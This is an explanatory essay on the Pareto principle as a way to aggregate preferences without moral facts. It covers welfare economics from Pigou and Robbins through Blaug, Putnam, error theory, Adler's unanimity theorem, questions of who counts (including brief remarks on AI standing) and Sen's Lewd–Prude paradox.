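# The Pareto principle as a way to combine preferences without moral facts

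## The unanimity rule and why value sceptics fall back on it

The Pareto principle ranks one outcome above another if everyone affected prefers the first to the second. It is named after Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923), an Italian engineer who became an economist, and differs from the "80/20 rule", which management books also call the Pareto principle. It is a central tool of welfare economics, the branch of economics that judges policies and distributions of resources. Social choice theorists, who study how to combine many individual rankings into a single group ranking, often call it unanimity.

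The Pareto principle appeals especially to people who doubt that anything is objectively valuable. They still share a budget or a country with others who want different things, so they need some way to decide. Most methods start from a moral premise, such as that total happiness is what matters or that the worst off come first. The Pareto principle seems to assume far less, since it ranks one outcome above another because everyone prefers it.

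### Definitions

The Pareto principle has a weak and a strong version. The weak version ranks outcome x above outcome y if every person prefers x to y. The strong version ranks x above y if at least one person prefers x and nobody prefers y. It is called strong because it ranks every pair that the weak version ranks, as well as pairs about which some people are indifferent and the rest agree. Sen gives the weak version in the text of his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999), and the strong one in a footnote.

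The baseline is the state against which people measure gains and losses, often the status quo. A Pareto improvement is a change from the baseline that at least one person prefers and nobody opposes. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no Pareto improvement on it is feasible. This is a weaker condition than the word "optimal" suggests. If one man owns everything in a country and wants to keep it all, the arrangement is Pareto-optimal, because he would oppose any transfer.

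Many writers add a veto rule to the Pareto principle without noticing that it is a separate rule. The veto rule keeps the baseline in place unless a change is a Pareto improvement, so it settles every disagreement in favour of the baseline. The Pareto principle does not imply this, because it covers only cases in which people agree. When one person objects to a change that everyone else wants, the principle ranks neither the change nor the baseline above the other. Someone may have good grounds for adding a veto (the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell came close to demanding one for taxation), but the Pareto principle does not supply them.

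A writer can move from one rule to the other within a few pages. In *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* (1956), the libertarian economist Murray Rothbard first argues that economists can call a change a gain in "social utility" only if it leaves nobody worse off. If even one person loses, they can say nothing either way. By the end of the discussion he is asking which changes could qualify if "all changes must injure nobody". Perhaps he means only that a change that injures someone cannot be called "socially useful". Read literally, though, his words mean that no policy may injure anyone, which doesn't follow from economists being unable to judge the policies that do.

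### Four options and three people

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cleo face four options, with S as the baseline. The numbers show only the order in which each person ranks the options. Ana's 9 means that she prefers Q to anything she has marked lower, not that she likes Q nine times as much as R, and we cannot compare it with Cleo's −1.

| Option | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Strong Pareto principle, against S | Veto rule, with S as baseline |
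|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | stays unless replaced |
| P | 3 | 1 | 0 | ranks above S | may replace S |
| Q | 9 | 8 | −1 | no verdict | may not replace S |
| R | 1 | 4 | 2 | ranks above S | may replace S |

R beats S even under the weak principle, since all three people prefer it. P beats S only under the strong principle, because Cleo is indifferent between them. Ana and Ben like Q best and Cleo likes it least, so neither version ranks Q against S. P and R are also unranked, because Ana prefers P while Ben and Cleo prefer R, and neither version decides by majority. The strong principle ranks two of the six possible pairs, and the weak principle ranks one.

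The Pareto ranking is incomplete because it leaves some pairs of options unranked. A complete ranking would place one option above the other, or rank them as equal, for every pair. Unranked pairs are not ties. If they were, Q would be equal to both P and S, so P and S would be equal, but P ranks above S.

Adding up the rows would fill the gaps, but the totals depend on how somebody chose to write down the preferences as numbers. With the current numbers, Q comes first with 16, followed by R with 7, P with 4 and S with 0. If Cleo's −1 for Q became −1,000, her order of preference would stay the same, but Q would come last.

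Every option in this set except S is Pareto-optimal, because moving from P, Q or R to any other option leaves somebody worse off. Q is Pareto-optimal even though it is not a Pareto improvement on S, so knowing that an outcome is Pareto-optimal does not tell us that everyone would have agreed to move there. Hands (2013), in *Mark Blaug on the normativity of welfare economics*, points out that even when only two people trade two goods, there are infinitely many Pareto-optimal allocations. The principle ranks none of them above any other.

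### What a value sceptic gives up

The sharpest form of doubt about value is moral error theory, which the philosopher J. L. Mackie set out in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). Mackie held that moral judgements claim to state facts. A person who calls cruelty wrong means that it is out of bounds for everyone, including people who enjoy it, and is not just voicing dislike. Mackie argued that no such facts exist, so these judgements are untrue. Part of his case was that people's moral codes seem to follow from their ways of life and not the other way round. He also thought that objective values would be strange, unlike anything else in the universe, and that people would need an equally strange faculty to detect them.

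Mackie's error theory rejects categorical reasons, which are supposed to bind a person whatever he or she wants. "Keep your promise", for example, is not ordinarily meant only for people who care about keeping promises. An error theorist can still accept hypothetical reasons, which are reasons to do something because it serves what one already wants. Someone who wants to stay dry has a reason to take an umbrella, and the reason lapses if she doesn't mind the rain. The term "value sceptics" covers error theorists and a wider group of doubters: people who think that moral talk expresses attitudes and describes nothing, people who think that values hold only relative to a culture, and people who are simply not convinced that there are moral facts.

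The table shows why unanimity looks safe to value sceptics. An adviser can give each of the three people a hypothetical reason to choose R over S, namely that R is better given what that person wants. The same reasoning supports Q for Ana and Ben, but not for Cleo, who prefers S. Telling her to accept Q anyway because the others gain so much would be offering her a reason that holds regardless of what she wants. If she cared enough about the others to welcome Q, her ranking would already reflect that. Any rule that picks Q over S therefore overrides Cleo's preference, and a sceptic can't appeal to a moral fact to justify doing so.

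### How unanimity became what was left over

Economists came to the unanimity rule by a different route, mainly by giving up the broadly utilitarian approach of English welfare economics before the 1930s. Welfare economists had followed Jeremy Bentham in judging a policy by the total satisfaction it produced, and they thought this showed that moving income from rich to poor was, other things equal, a good idea.

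Arthur Cecil Pigou, a Cambridge professor, published the best-known version in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). The more income a person has, the weaker the wants that the last pound of it satisfies. Pigou argued that moving a pound from a rich man to a poor man "of similar temperament" therefore satisfies a stronger want in place of a weaker one and raises total satisfaction, provided that the transfer does not shrink the national income. He added that much of what rich people enjoy in their wealth is being richer than others, and that they keep this enjoyment if all rich people become poorer together.

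Pigou conceded that the gain from transfers would be "seriously doubtful" if the rich were by nature better at getting satisfaction out of income. He also considered the milder suggestion that upbringing makes them better at it. He replied that poor people might waste a sudden windfall, but that over a generation a higher income would develop their capacity to enjoy it.

Lionel Robbins (1932) thought that no reply of this kind could work. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* he accepted that a person ranks each additional unit of a good lower than the last, but this is a fact about one person's ordering. Pigou's conclusion needs an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another person's loss. Robbins argued that economics neither contains nor needs such judgements. To explain why someone buys bread, an economist has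 to know how the buyer ranks the loaf against other uses of sixpence and how the baker ranks the alternatives, but not whether the buyer enjoys the bread more than the baker enjoys the sixpence.

Robbins asked how people would settle a dispute about satisfaction. If two observers disagree about whether a man prefers one good to another at certain prices, they can ask him or watch what he does. But suppose they disagree about whether a man with £1,000 a year gets more satisfaction from his income than a man with £2,000. Each man may insist that he gets more, and a blood test would not settle the matter. Robbins imagined a visitor from another civilisation who claimed that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower caste. Robbins expected people to call the claim hateful, but he thought nobody could refute it. Pigou had set aside the possibility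 of such differences, but on Robbins's account no observation could rule them out, and Western democracies assume equal capacities for satisfaction because the assumption is convenient or because they hold it as an ethical standard.

*On the Role of Values in Economic Science*, by Scarantino, recounts that the journals were largely hostile to Robbins's view. Edwin Cannan complained that economists who declined to know what "better off" means would have no advice to offer. Lindley Fraser replied that uncertainty about other people runs through all social life and is no reason to stop making judgements. In 1938 Terence Hutchison went further and proposed defining comparisons of different people's satisfaction by observable reactions to stimuli, which would make them as scientific as anything else in economics. Hutchison's point has some force, because once people agree on a test, they can use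 it to settle disputes. But somebody must first decide that the test measures satisfaction, and Robbins held that this decision is a convention.

Robbins's second argument in the same chapter gets less attention than the dispute over measurement, but it matters more to a value sceptic. Even if satisfactions were comparable and a policy would raise the total, he wrote, it would not follow that anyone ought to carry the policy out, because that inference assumes an obligation to raise the total. A future brain scanner might resolve the doubt about comparisons, but it would not answer this argument. Robbins thought that economics could offer only advice of the form "If you want to do this, then you must do that", which is almost word for word a hypothetical reason. He wrote, "If we disagree about ends it is a case of thy blood or mine", though he allowed that people might instead live and let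 live, depending on how much the difference mattered and how strong their opponents were.

None of this made Robbins an error theorist, or even an opponent of redistribution. He was separating what science can establish from what it cannot, and he had moral views that he was willing to act on. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, his 1938 reply to the economist Roy Harrod, he called the practical implications of their differences "very slender". Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes* quotes passages from the reply in which he describes his politics as "provisional utilitarianism" and says that economists should keep assuming equal capacities for satisfaction, so long as they admit that the assumption comes from outside their science. The reply also contains the line "Every mind is inscrutable to every other mind", which Sen attributes to Robbins, though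 Robbins was quoting the Victorian economist William Stanley Jevons.

Economists mostly took from him the prohibition on comparing one person's gain with another's loss. Without such comparisons they could no longer total the effects of a policy, so they needed a test that did not rely on totals. Pareto's test was already available and had survived the attack "unscathed", as Econlib's *The Poverty of Social Choice* puts it, because unanimity requires neither measuring anyone's happiness nor comparing it with anyone else's. According to Sen, from the 1940s a "new welfare economics" used the Pareto comparison as its one basic criterion of social improvement. Its founders also looked for ways to go beyond that comparison. Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks asked whether the winners from a change could compensate the losers, while Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson let economists add a society's own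 ethical judgements. The two pairs disagreed about whether such tests involve value judgements. Kaldor and Hicks assumed, according to Scarantino, that a policy test without interpersonal comparisons would be free of values, whereas Mongin's *Value Judgments and Value Neutrality in Economics* says that Bergson and Samuelson treated the Pareto criterion as a value judgement that everybody shares. The question remains in dispute.

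Pigou's transfer takes a pound from someone who wants to keep it, so the Pareto principle does not rank the transfer above leaving the pound where it is. This removed the economist's argument for a graduated income tax. But the principle does not rank leaving the pound where it is above the transfer either, and to conclude that it favours the existing distribution is to apply the veto rule again. Robbins had warned against reading approval into whatever distribution a market settles on: "There is no penumbra of approbation round the theory of equilibrium."

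## Whether the rule can be justified without moral facts

Spelled out for the choice between R and the baseline S, the value sceptic's defence of the Pareto principle has four steps:

1. Ana, Ben and Cleo each prefer R to S.
2. Anyone who prefers R to S has a hypothetical reason to back R when those are the only two options.
3. So Ana, Ben and Cleo each have a reason to back R.
4. An adviser can therefore recommend R over S to every one of them, by pointing out that it is what he or she wants.

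We can call this the own-reasons argument. The adviser never claims that R is good, or that it is best from an impartial standpoint. The three people don't need to like R for the same reason. If someone asks why the group should rank R above S, the adviser has a separate answer for each of Ana, Ben and Cleo, but none for the group as such.

The argument supports the weak Pareto principle better than the strong one. Cleo is indifferent between P and S, so she has no reason to support or oppose P. The adviser can recommend P to Ana and Ben, but can only tell Cleo that P is no worse by her own preferences.

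### Who the advice is for

Vanberg, in *Democracy, Citizen Sovereignty and Constitutional Economics*, applies this reasoning to whole societies. He defends constitutional economics, the field James Buchanan founded to study how rules shape people's dealings with one another. Vanberg argues that its recommendations are not value judgements, just as an engineer's interest in solving human problems does not turn engineering into "a normative physics". They are hypothetical imperatives, the only kind of advice that Robbins thought economics could offer. We can assess such advice without settling a moral question. It is false if the remedy does not work, needs refining if a better one exists, and is irrelevant to anyone who doesn't care about the problem.

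Vanberg thinks that traditional welfare economics lacks relevance. Citizens have little use for knowing which policy would maximise total welfare if that policy might leave them worse off, and politicians care only as far as it helps their careers. He therefore doubts that welfare economists have an audience beyond themselves. Citizens would, however, want to hear about a change that benefits them along with everyone else, and their agreement is the test of whether an economist has found one. Vanberg accepts that this test can fail, because people may misunderstand how a change would work or withhold agreement for tactical reasons.

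In *The behavioural economist and the social planner* (2013), Robert Sugden, another economist in this tradition, favours addressing economic advice to individuals. Economists conventionally write for an imagined social planner, a benevolent despot who wants to maximise society's overall well-being and will listen to their advice. As Thoma (2020) summarises Sugden's book *The Community of Advantage* (2018), economists have to show each citizen that a policy is in her interests, and can do this only by appealing to her interests as she sees them. This suits a value sceptic, who would have to find the planner a reason to care about everybody, because a citizen already cares about what she wants.

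G. C. Archibald, in 1959, and the Dutch economist Pieter Hennipman, in 1992, defended Pareto efficiency (another name for Pareto optimality) with arguments that Hands reconstructs. Archibald held that economists can take people's wants as given and study which arrangements satisfy them, as they do when they study a single consumer, and that the conclusions have "no prescriptive force". Hennipman added that the theory yields recommendations only for people who accept efficiency as a goal. Their advice takes the form "if you want efficiency, do this", whereas the own-reasons argument appeals to Cleo's preference for R over S, and she may never have thought about efficiency. Archibald and Hennipman show that someone can study efficiency without endorsing it, but they don't explain why anybody should make it a goal.

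### The value judgements that Blaug found

Mark Blaug, a historian of economics, thought that nobody could call an outcome efficient without making value judgements. In a passage from 1978 that Hands quotes, he listed three of them behind the concept of Pareto optimality:

- Every individual is the best judge of his or her own welfare.
- Social welfare depends only on the welfare of individuals.
- Nobody may compare the welfare of different individuals.

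Hennipman replied that the first two are value judgements only if one assumes that Pareto-optimal outcomes are desirable. He said that economists had traditionally used "welfare" to mean whatever people prefer, without suggesting that it was good in any higher sense. He also thought the ban on comparisons was not "undeniably" a value judgement. Hands agrees, and treats the ban as a view about the limits of scientific tools.

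Hennipman also thought Blaug's reading was dangerous, because economists who gave efficiency an ethical meaning would end up praising it wherever they found it. "One may very well prefer an inefficient to an efficient Gestapo", he wrote. He was using "efficient" in its everyday sense, in which a secret police force becomes more efficient if it arrests more people with the same staff. That change could be a Pareto improvement if only the officers' preferences counted, but not if the victims' preferences counted too, since the victims would oppose it. So the example shows that efficiency has no value apart from the ends it serves, and also that we can't judge whether something is Pareto efficient without first deciding whose preferences to include.

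Hands is not persuaded by the wider complaint. Blaug was pointing out that Pareto optimality contains a notion of the good, roughly that it is good to satisfy people's preferences. Blaug's observation does not commit economists to accept that notion, much less to accept it as the only one, and it encourages them to consider others.

In a 1993 reply, Blaug rested his case on the first judgement, that consumers know what is good for them. He argued that no observation of consumers could force anyone to give up this belief. Hands objects that this depends on what "good for them" means. If it meant whatever helps a person's genes to survive, observation could show that some consumers choose badly. Hands also separates the idea that consumers are free to choose from the idea that whatever they choose is in their best interest. Blaug and Hennipman had both treated these two ideas as one.

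The own-reasons argument doesn't depend on any of Blaug's three judgements. The adviser tells Cleo that R gives her what she prefers, which may or may not be good for her. He makes no claim about social welfare, and he doesn't need to forbid comparisons between people because he makes none. But if he also says that society is better off with R, he needs at least Blaug's first two judgements. Blaug was therefore right about economists who use Pareto efficiency to praise a policy, as most do, and Hennipman admitted this about his profession's practice.

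### Putnam's dilemma

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam attacked the search for a neutral criterion in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002). He called Pareto optimality "terribly weak" because even the defeat of Nazi Germany fails to meet it, since Adolf Hitler ended up worse off. Strictly, the defeat was not a Pareto improvement, so the principle does not imply that it made things better or worse. Putnam's more important objection is that the criterion is not neutral when people favour it because they think everyone's right to maximise his or her own utility is equally important, which is a value judgement.

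Mises Wire's *Putnam on Objective Ethics in Economics* argues that the Pareto principle faces a dilemma. If values are subjective, the claim that Pareto improvements are desirable is just another preference, and people who don't share it can ignore it. If the claim is objectively true, sceptics can no longer dismiss other value judgements on the ground that none are objectively true. They would have to consider the views that the worst off should come first or that total happiness is what matters.

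A value sceptic has to accept that the principle is a preference, so he can't claim that Pareto improvements are desirable whatever anyone thinks of them. This is a much smaller problem for the own-reasons argument, which relies only on the preferences of Ana, Ben and Cleo. Cleo's reason for backing R was only ever meant to be a preference, so calling it one is no objection. But the argument gives no reason to an outsider who doesn't care what the three of them want.

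### What error theory spares

The own-reasons argument also assumes that there are hypothetical reasons, and error theorists disagree about whether there are any. *A New Argument for Moral Error Theory* divides current error theories into two main kinds. Richard Joyce (2001), like Mackie, objects to categorical reasons. Jonas Olson (2014) and Bart Streumer (2017) object to irreducible normativity, the idea that a fact can count in favour of an action and that this is not just a matter of what someone wants or of any other ordinary fact.

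If Joyce is right, the argument needs no change, because Cleo's reason to back R comes from what she wants. Olson also allows talk of hypothetical reasons, but when he says that Cleo has a reason to back R, he means only that backing R is a way for her to get what she wants. The adviser can still truthfully tell each of the three this, but on Olson's view he is only giving them information.

Streumer's theory covers every normative judgement, including the judgement that people ought to take the means to their own ends. He argues that two properties are identical if nothing could have one without the other. Two actions alike in every descriptive respect must also be alike in whether they are right or wrong, so for every normative property there is a descriptive property that necessarily belongs to exactly the same things. He infers that there are no irreducibly normative properties. Since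 he also denies that normative judgements merely describe things, he concludes that they are all untrue. Streumer thinks nobody can really believe this theory.

If Streumer's theory is true anyway, Cleo has no reason to back R even though she prefers it, and the adviser cannot recommend R to anyone. It is still a fact that all three prefer R to S, and that R will come about if they back it. People often act on facts like these without asking whether they have a reason to. *An Albertian View of Buchanan's Contractarianism* (Brennan and Kliemt 2022) explains that the German philosopher Hans Albert had already proposed replacing "do this to achieve that" in economic advice with "this causes that", and leaving people to use the information as they liked. An adviser who accepted Streumer's theory could still work in this way, but could no longer say that the Pareto principle is better supported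 than its rivals, since nothing would support any of them.

The Pareto principle is harder to defend as a moral truth. *A New Argument for Moral Error Theory* starts from a theorem by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about which populations are better than others. One of its five conditions is a very weak relative of the Pareto principle. Under this condition, if two populations are the same size, the first is better if everyone in it is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, other things being equal. Another condition implies that adding people with good lives is at least as good as adding enough people with sufficiently terrible ones. The five conditions cannot all be true, though all of them look undeniable. The paper argues that if such conditions are part of the concept of morality, the contradiction makes every moral judgement untrue. A Pareto-like principle is therefore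 part of the case for error theory. This argument does not apply to an adviser who recommends R to Cleo because she prefers it, since he has not said that R is morally better.

### Planners and advisers with no stake

The own-reasons argument gives Ana, Ben and Cleo reasons to back R. It gives none to someone who decides for them and has nothing to gain from the decision, such as a planner, a civil servant or an AI system. Vanberg asked why politicians would want to maximise total welfare, and one can also ask why they would want what all citizens prefer. A politician who hopes for re-election may have a reason to choose R, but loses that reason if a rich donor prefers S. An AI system with no stake in the outcome has no hypothetical reason to choose R unless somebody has given it a goal that R would serve, such as satisfying all three people's preferences. Its builders may have had good reasons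 for choosing that goal, but those reasons have to come from what the builders want.

Brennan and Kliemt raise a related objection about advisers. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each consult the same economist, who finds that Q is best for Ana but harmful to Cleo. If the economist's job is to serve her clients' ends without judging them, she has no neutral reason to hide Q from Ana. If she advised only on changes that suit everyone, she would be censoring Ana's ends, which requires a value judgement.

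Brennan and Kliemt compare the economist with a doctor. Traditional medical ethics requires a doctor to put her own patient first. She recommends a vaccine only if it is likely to do that patient more good than harm, however much it would help the population to reach herd immunity. Before hospitals adopted formal rules for allocating organs, many doctors complained that they could not weigh one patient's prospects against another's and stay faithful to their role. A professional may instead decide to serve everyone, but Brennan and Kliemt consider this an ethical commitment. They accuse Buchanan, and followers such as Vanberg and Sugden, of passing it off as part of scientific method.

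Vanberg's partial answer is that constitutional economists choose which questions to ask, but their answers are still statements of fact. This is true of individual findings. If R suits all three people, it does so whatever led the economist to look for it. But his answer doesn't explain why an adviser should look only for changes that suit everyone. A value sceptic can give only a personal reason, such as that she likes to see everybody satisfied or that all three clients are paying her. An adviser with different tastes or a single client could ignore that reason.

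### From agreeing on a change to accepting a rule

The own-reasons argument does not support the veto rule. It gives Ana and Ben reasons to back Q, and to go ahead without Cleo if they can. Cleo has a reason to want a veto, because it would protect her from Q, but Ana and Ben have no such reason in this choice. Brennan and Kliemt reach the same conclusion from Buchanan's own description of citizens as "sovereigns". If citizens are sovereign over their ends, they have no obligation to respect anyone else's ends.

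Ana and Ben may still have reasons to accept a veto. They may want to avoid a fight with Cleo, or worry that they will lose the next dispute. Buchanan's programme relies heavily on this kind of uncertainty about future disputes. But these reasons depend on circumstances, and they are weakest for people who dislike the baseline and are powerful enough to win most disputes. People who like the baseline already have a reason to accept the veto rule, because it lets them block changes.

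Even R becomes harder to recommend when all four options are available. R is Cleo's first choice, but it is Ben's second and Ana's third. Ana has a reason to back R over S and a reason to hold out for P or Q. So although the adviser can tell all three that R is better than S by their own preferences, he cannot tell all three to choose R.

Another difficulty is that people can agree on R without wanting a rule that follows unanimous preferences in general. In Brennan and Kliemt's example, everyone may want to survive, but a person who can defend himself may see no need for a rule that protects everyone's survival.

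This gap is narrower for the Pareto principle than for the protection of life. The weak principle ranks x above y only when everyone prefers x to y, so no one disputes the ranking when it is made. But a person may still refuse to commit to acting on such rankings. Suppose the group adopts a rule that it will move from S to R as soon as everyone prefers R to S. Ana can then no longer refuse R in order to hold out for P, which she might otherwise have got. She might also expect to make mistakes, and prefer a rule that gives her time to reconsider. To justify the rule to her, an adviser would need to know what she thinks of the rule and its alternatives, and he cannot infer that from her preference for R over S.

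### Utilitarianism from the same starting point

Hypothetical reasons do not seem to single out the Pareto principle, since error theorists who rely on them do not all arrive at it. In *Utilitarianism for the Error Theorist*, Jaquet arrives at utilitarianism. He assumes that people who have concluded that all their moral thinking is false should keep it as a useful fiction. They would accept in everyday life that torture is wrong, while admitting in a philosophy seminar that this is not true. Jaquet argues that they should choose the fiction whose acceptance would maximise overall well-being. His "should" is prudential, and he addresses it only to people with certain common desires, such as the desire to cooperate and to settle conflicts peacefully.

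The first part of his argument relies on unanimity. People who adopted different fictions would find it harder to settle their conflicts, so they need to share one, and they will share one only if it is "at least minimally attractive to everyone". Jaquet then claims that a fiction will pass this test only if people would choose it behind a veil of ignorance, where they know everything about the world except which position in it they will occupy. If there are *n* positions and a person has an equal chance of each, her expected well-being under a fiction is

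(well-being in position 1 + … + well-being in position *n*) / *n*.

This is the total divided by *n*, so a person who maximises her expected well-being will choose the fiction with the largest total.

John Rawls, who made the veil of ignorance famous, objected to an earlier argument of this type. Jaquet illustrates the objection with two arrangements for two people, one giving them 100 and 20 units of well-being and the other giving them 40 and 60. The first has the larger total, 120 against 100, but people who did not know their chances might choose the second to be safe, since the worse-off person would have 40 instead of 20. On Jaquet's reading, Rawls kept people from knowing their chances because he wanted the procedure to match our moral intuitions. Jaquet answers that an error theorist has no reason to trust those intuitions, which seems a fair reply.

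The argument also has an earlier weakness, which the same numbers illustrate. Suppose that each person would have only 10 units if they shared no fiction. Both arrangements would then be attractive to both people, so the requirement of minimal attractiveness does not decide between them. The person who would get 60 units under one and 20 under the other would prefer the first, and in real life she knows which person she is. Vanberg objects to hypothetical contracts in general on the ground that people who know who they are have little use for advice about what they would choose if they did not. Adding one person's well-being to another's also requires interpersonal comparisons, which Robbins thought no observation could settle. Jaquet's argument does give error theorists a prudential reason to look for principles that everyone can live with. But many sets of principles may meet that condition,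 and picking out the utilitarian set requires both the veil of ignorance and interpersonal comparisons.

### Unanimity among ideal advisers

Unanimity can also matter to people who believe in moral facts. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, sets error theory aside and examines the view that moral facts consist in what a community of advisers, who are actual people, would prefer if they were rational, well informed and impartial. If they would all then prefer x to y, x is morally better. They cannot all be mistaken about this, because their preferences make it true.

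The view needs some account of the moral facts when advisers disagree. Adler proves that if there are more than two options, only one rule meets the following conditions:

- The rule must work for every possible combination of rankings by the advisers.
- If every adviser prefers x to y, x is better than y.
- If every adviser ranks x at least as high as y, x is at least as good as y.
- All advisers count equally.
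- The comparison between x and y depends only on how the advisers rank those two.

The rule that meets Adler's conditions is what he calls the Unanimity Rule, under which x is at least as good as y if and only if every adviser ranks x at least as high as y. If one adviser prefers x and another prefers y, neither option is better and they are not equally good. Adler did not assume the strong Pareto principle, because it makes x better in some cases where the advisers do not fully agree, but the principle follows from his conditions.

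The result depends on how far ideal advisers could disagree. Adler finds it hard to believe that any of them would prefer the torture of 100,000 babies to the torture of none. He finds it easier to believe that they might rank physical injury, loss of liberty and pain in any order. If they could disagree only in certain limited ways, majority voting would also meet the remaining conditions. As long as wide disagreement is possible in enough other choices, Adler can exclude majority voting by requiring that the same pattern of rankings always produce the same verdict, whatever the options are. He concedes that the Unanimity Rule may leave too many options unranked, and that this might be a reason to drop the condition about comparing two options at a time.

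On one side of Putnam's dilemma, anyone who thinks the Pareto principle is objectively true has to explain why other principles are not true as well. A value sceptic cannot take this side, but Adler's theorem offers a reply to those who do. If moral facts consist in the preferences of ideal advisers, and these advisers could disagree about almost anything, then no rule that ranks more pairs of options than the Pareto principle meets Adler's conditions.

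This would not give Cleo a veto. The advisers rank outcomes impartially, whereas Ana, Ben and Cleo can rank them however they like. Every adviser might prefer Q to S, perhaps because two people gain from Q and only one loses. Q would then be morally better than S, even though Cleo objects. Her objection would matter only if at least one adviser shared it.

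## Deciding whose preferences count, and which of them

The Pareto principle compares options for a given group but does not determine who belongs to it. So far the group has been Ana, Ben and Cleo. If only Ana and Ben count, Q ranks above the other three options because both like it best, but if Cleo counts too, Q no longer ranks above any other option.

Ana and Ben might suggest settling Cleo's membership by unanimity, but they first need to know who votes. If only the two of them vote, and they care only about the four options, they will agree to leave her out. If all three vote, Cleo will object, and the principle will rank neither arrangement above the other. They could hold an earlier vote on who takes part, but that vote needs voters too. However many votes they add, the first one must have voters whom no vote selected.

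Majority rule has the same problem. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that women in the United States and elsewhere first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. Baum is discussing the proposal that an AI system should follow society's combined ethical views rather than views its designers pick. In the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's version, a very powerful AI would work out what humankind would want if people were much wiser, and the programmers would have no more say than anyone else. Choosing "humankind" is already a decision about whose views to include, and Baum argues that designers cannot leave that decision to the AI, because its answer would depend on whose views it consulted first.

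### Children, future people, animals and AI systems

Under the weak Pareto principle, enlarging the group never adds a ranking and often removes one. If everyone in the larger group prefers x to y, so does everyone in the smaller group, but the reverse may not be true. Under the strong principle, enlarging the group can add a ranking when all the existing members are indifferent. Suppose the people on a farm don't care which of two barns they build, since both cost the same, but their hens prefer the one with perches. The strong principle ranks that barn higher if the hens count too, but leaves the barns unranked if only people count.

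About a quarter of humanity is under 15. Baum thinks that leaving children out may matter little as long as their parents count, because parents invest so much in their children's success. Under unanimity, one parent's objection is enough to block a policy that would harm their child. But parents and children sometimes want different things, and including children directly would prevent many unanimous agreements. A three-year-old who hates injections could block a vaccination programme that every adult wants. Adults who answer that the child doesn't understand vaccines are denying that everyone is the best judge of their own welfare, and they then have to decide which people are exceptions.

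Future people are harder to include. If only living people count, and all of them prefer to use up a mineral that their great-grandchildren will need, the principle ranks using it up above saving it. Baum quotes the economist Stephen Marglin, who in 1963 thought it "axiomatic" that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of its present members. Future people may vastly outnumber the living, since the Earth should stay habitable for a few billion years. Nobody can ask them what they want, so a living person would have to speak for them, and the choice of spokesperson would affect what counts as unanimous. Who will exist also depends partly on what the living decide. If everyone who might exist counts, and they would all like to exist, the principle will not rank any two policies that lead to different people being born.

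If farm animals' preferences counted, almost no plan for a slaughterhouse would have unanimous support. Someone would also have to find out what the animals prefer. Baum notes that cows cannot fill in a questionnaire. Researchers can watch their behaviour or scan their brains, but they have to make sweeping assumptions to infer preferences from the results.

Baum reports opposing views on whether AI systems should have standing. F. Patrick Hubbard would give legal standing to an AI that can interact in complex ways, is conscious of itself and can pursue the benefit of a group. Roman Yampolskiy thinks people should not build AIs that would deserve standing. Baum worries that AIs could outvote everyone else because they are easy to copy, but also that excluding them for that reason would resemble apartheid. Copying matters much less under unanimity, where a million AIs with the same preferences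 have no more influence than one. But a single AI can break unanimity, and its builder may have chosen its preferences, so anyone who is free to add AIs to the group can block any change he dislikes by building one that objects to it.

The own-reasons argument supports counting the people whose cooperation a plan needs, because an adviser has to persuade them. Who belongs to this group is a matter of fact, but it leaves out infants, cows, the unborn and any adult too weak to obstruct the plan. Those left out then depend on members who care about them. For example, a cow's suffering can break unanimity if Ben minds it. An alternative is to count everyone whom the decision affects, but for a value sceptic this rule is no more than a preference, since it assumes that being affected gives someone a claim on the others.

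### Lewd, Prude and one book

When Ben objects on behalf of a cow, he expresses a preference about a life other than his own. People also have preferences about how other adults live, and those adults may not welcome such preferences. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, showed that when people have preferences like these, the Pareto principle can conflict with letting each person decide even a few private matters.

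His example has two people, Lewd and Prude, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious for its sex scenes. Prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would like even more for Prude to have to read it.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | nobody reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
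| Lewd | Prude reads | Lewd reads | nobody reads |

Suppose that each man has the final say over whether he himself reads the book when the other does not. Three rankings follow:

1. Lewd prefers reading the book to leaving it unread, so "Lewd reads" ranks above "nobody reads".
2. Prude prefers leaving it unread to reading it, so "nobody reads" ranks above "Prude reads".
3. Both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so by the weak Pareto principle "Prude reads" ranks above "Lewd reads".

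The rankings form a circle. Whichever outcome the two men pick, another one ranks above it.

The problem arises even when the two people's choices have no outcome in common. Take four options, w, x, y and z. Ana has the final say between w and x, and Ben has it between y and z. Ana's order of preference, from best to worst, is z, w, x, y, and Ben's is x, y, z, w. Ana's choice puts w above x. Both prefer x to y, so x is above y. Ben's choice puts y above z. Both prefer z to w, so z is above w, which makes the ranking circular. Sen's theorem is that no rule can avoid such circles if it works for every combination of preferences, satisfies the weak Pareto principle and gives each of at least two people the final say over at least one pair of options.

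The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed a solution in 1974 that lets people give up their rights, and Chang (2000) defends it in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*. Lewd and Prude can sign a contract under which Prude reads the book and Lewd doesn't. Since both prefer this to Lewd reading it, a liberal has no obvious ground for stopping them. Sen replied that Lewd could hardly make sure that Prude read the book. Chang answers that this practical difficulty doesn't affect whether the trade would be desirable if it could happen.

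Sen also suggested that the two men might refuse to trade because they believe in minding their own business, even if both would be happier with the trade. Whether the paradox survives depends on what "prefer" means. If it refers to happiness, both still prefer "Prude reads", and their refusal violates the Pareto principle. If it refers to what they would choose after considering everything, including their own principles, they no longer agree, and the Pareto principle does not apply. Chang takes the second view, which also fits the own-reasons argument. If Lewd cares more about his principles than his happiness, an adviser who tells him that the contract would make him happier has not given him a reason to sign.

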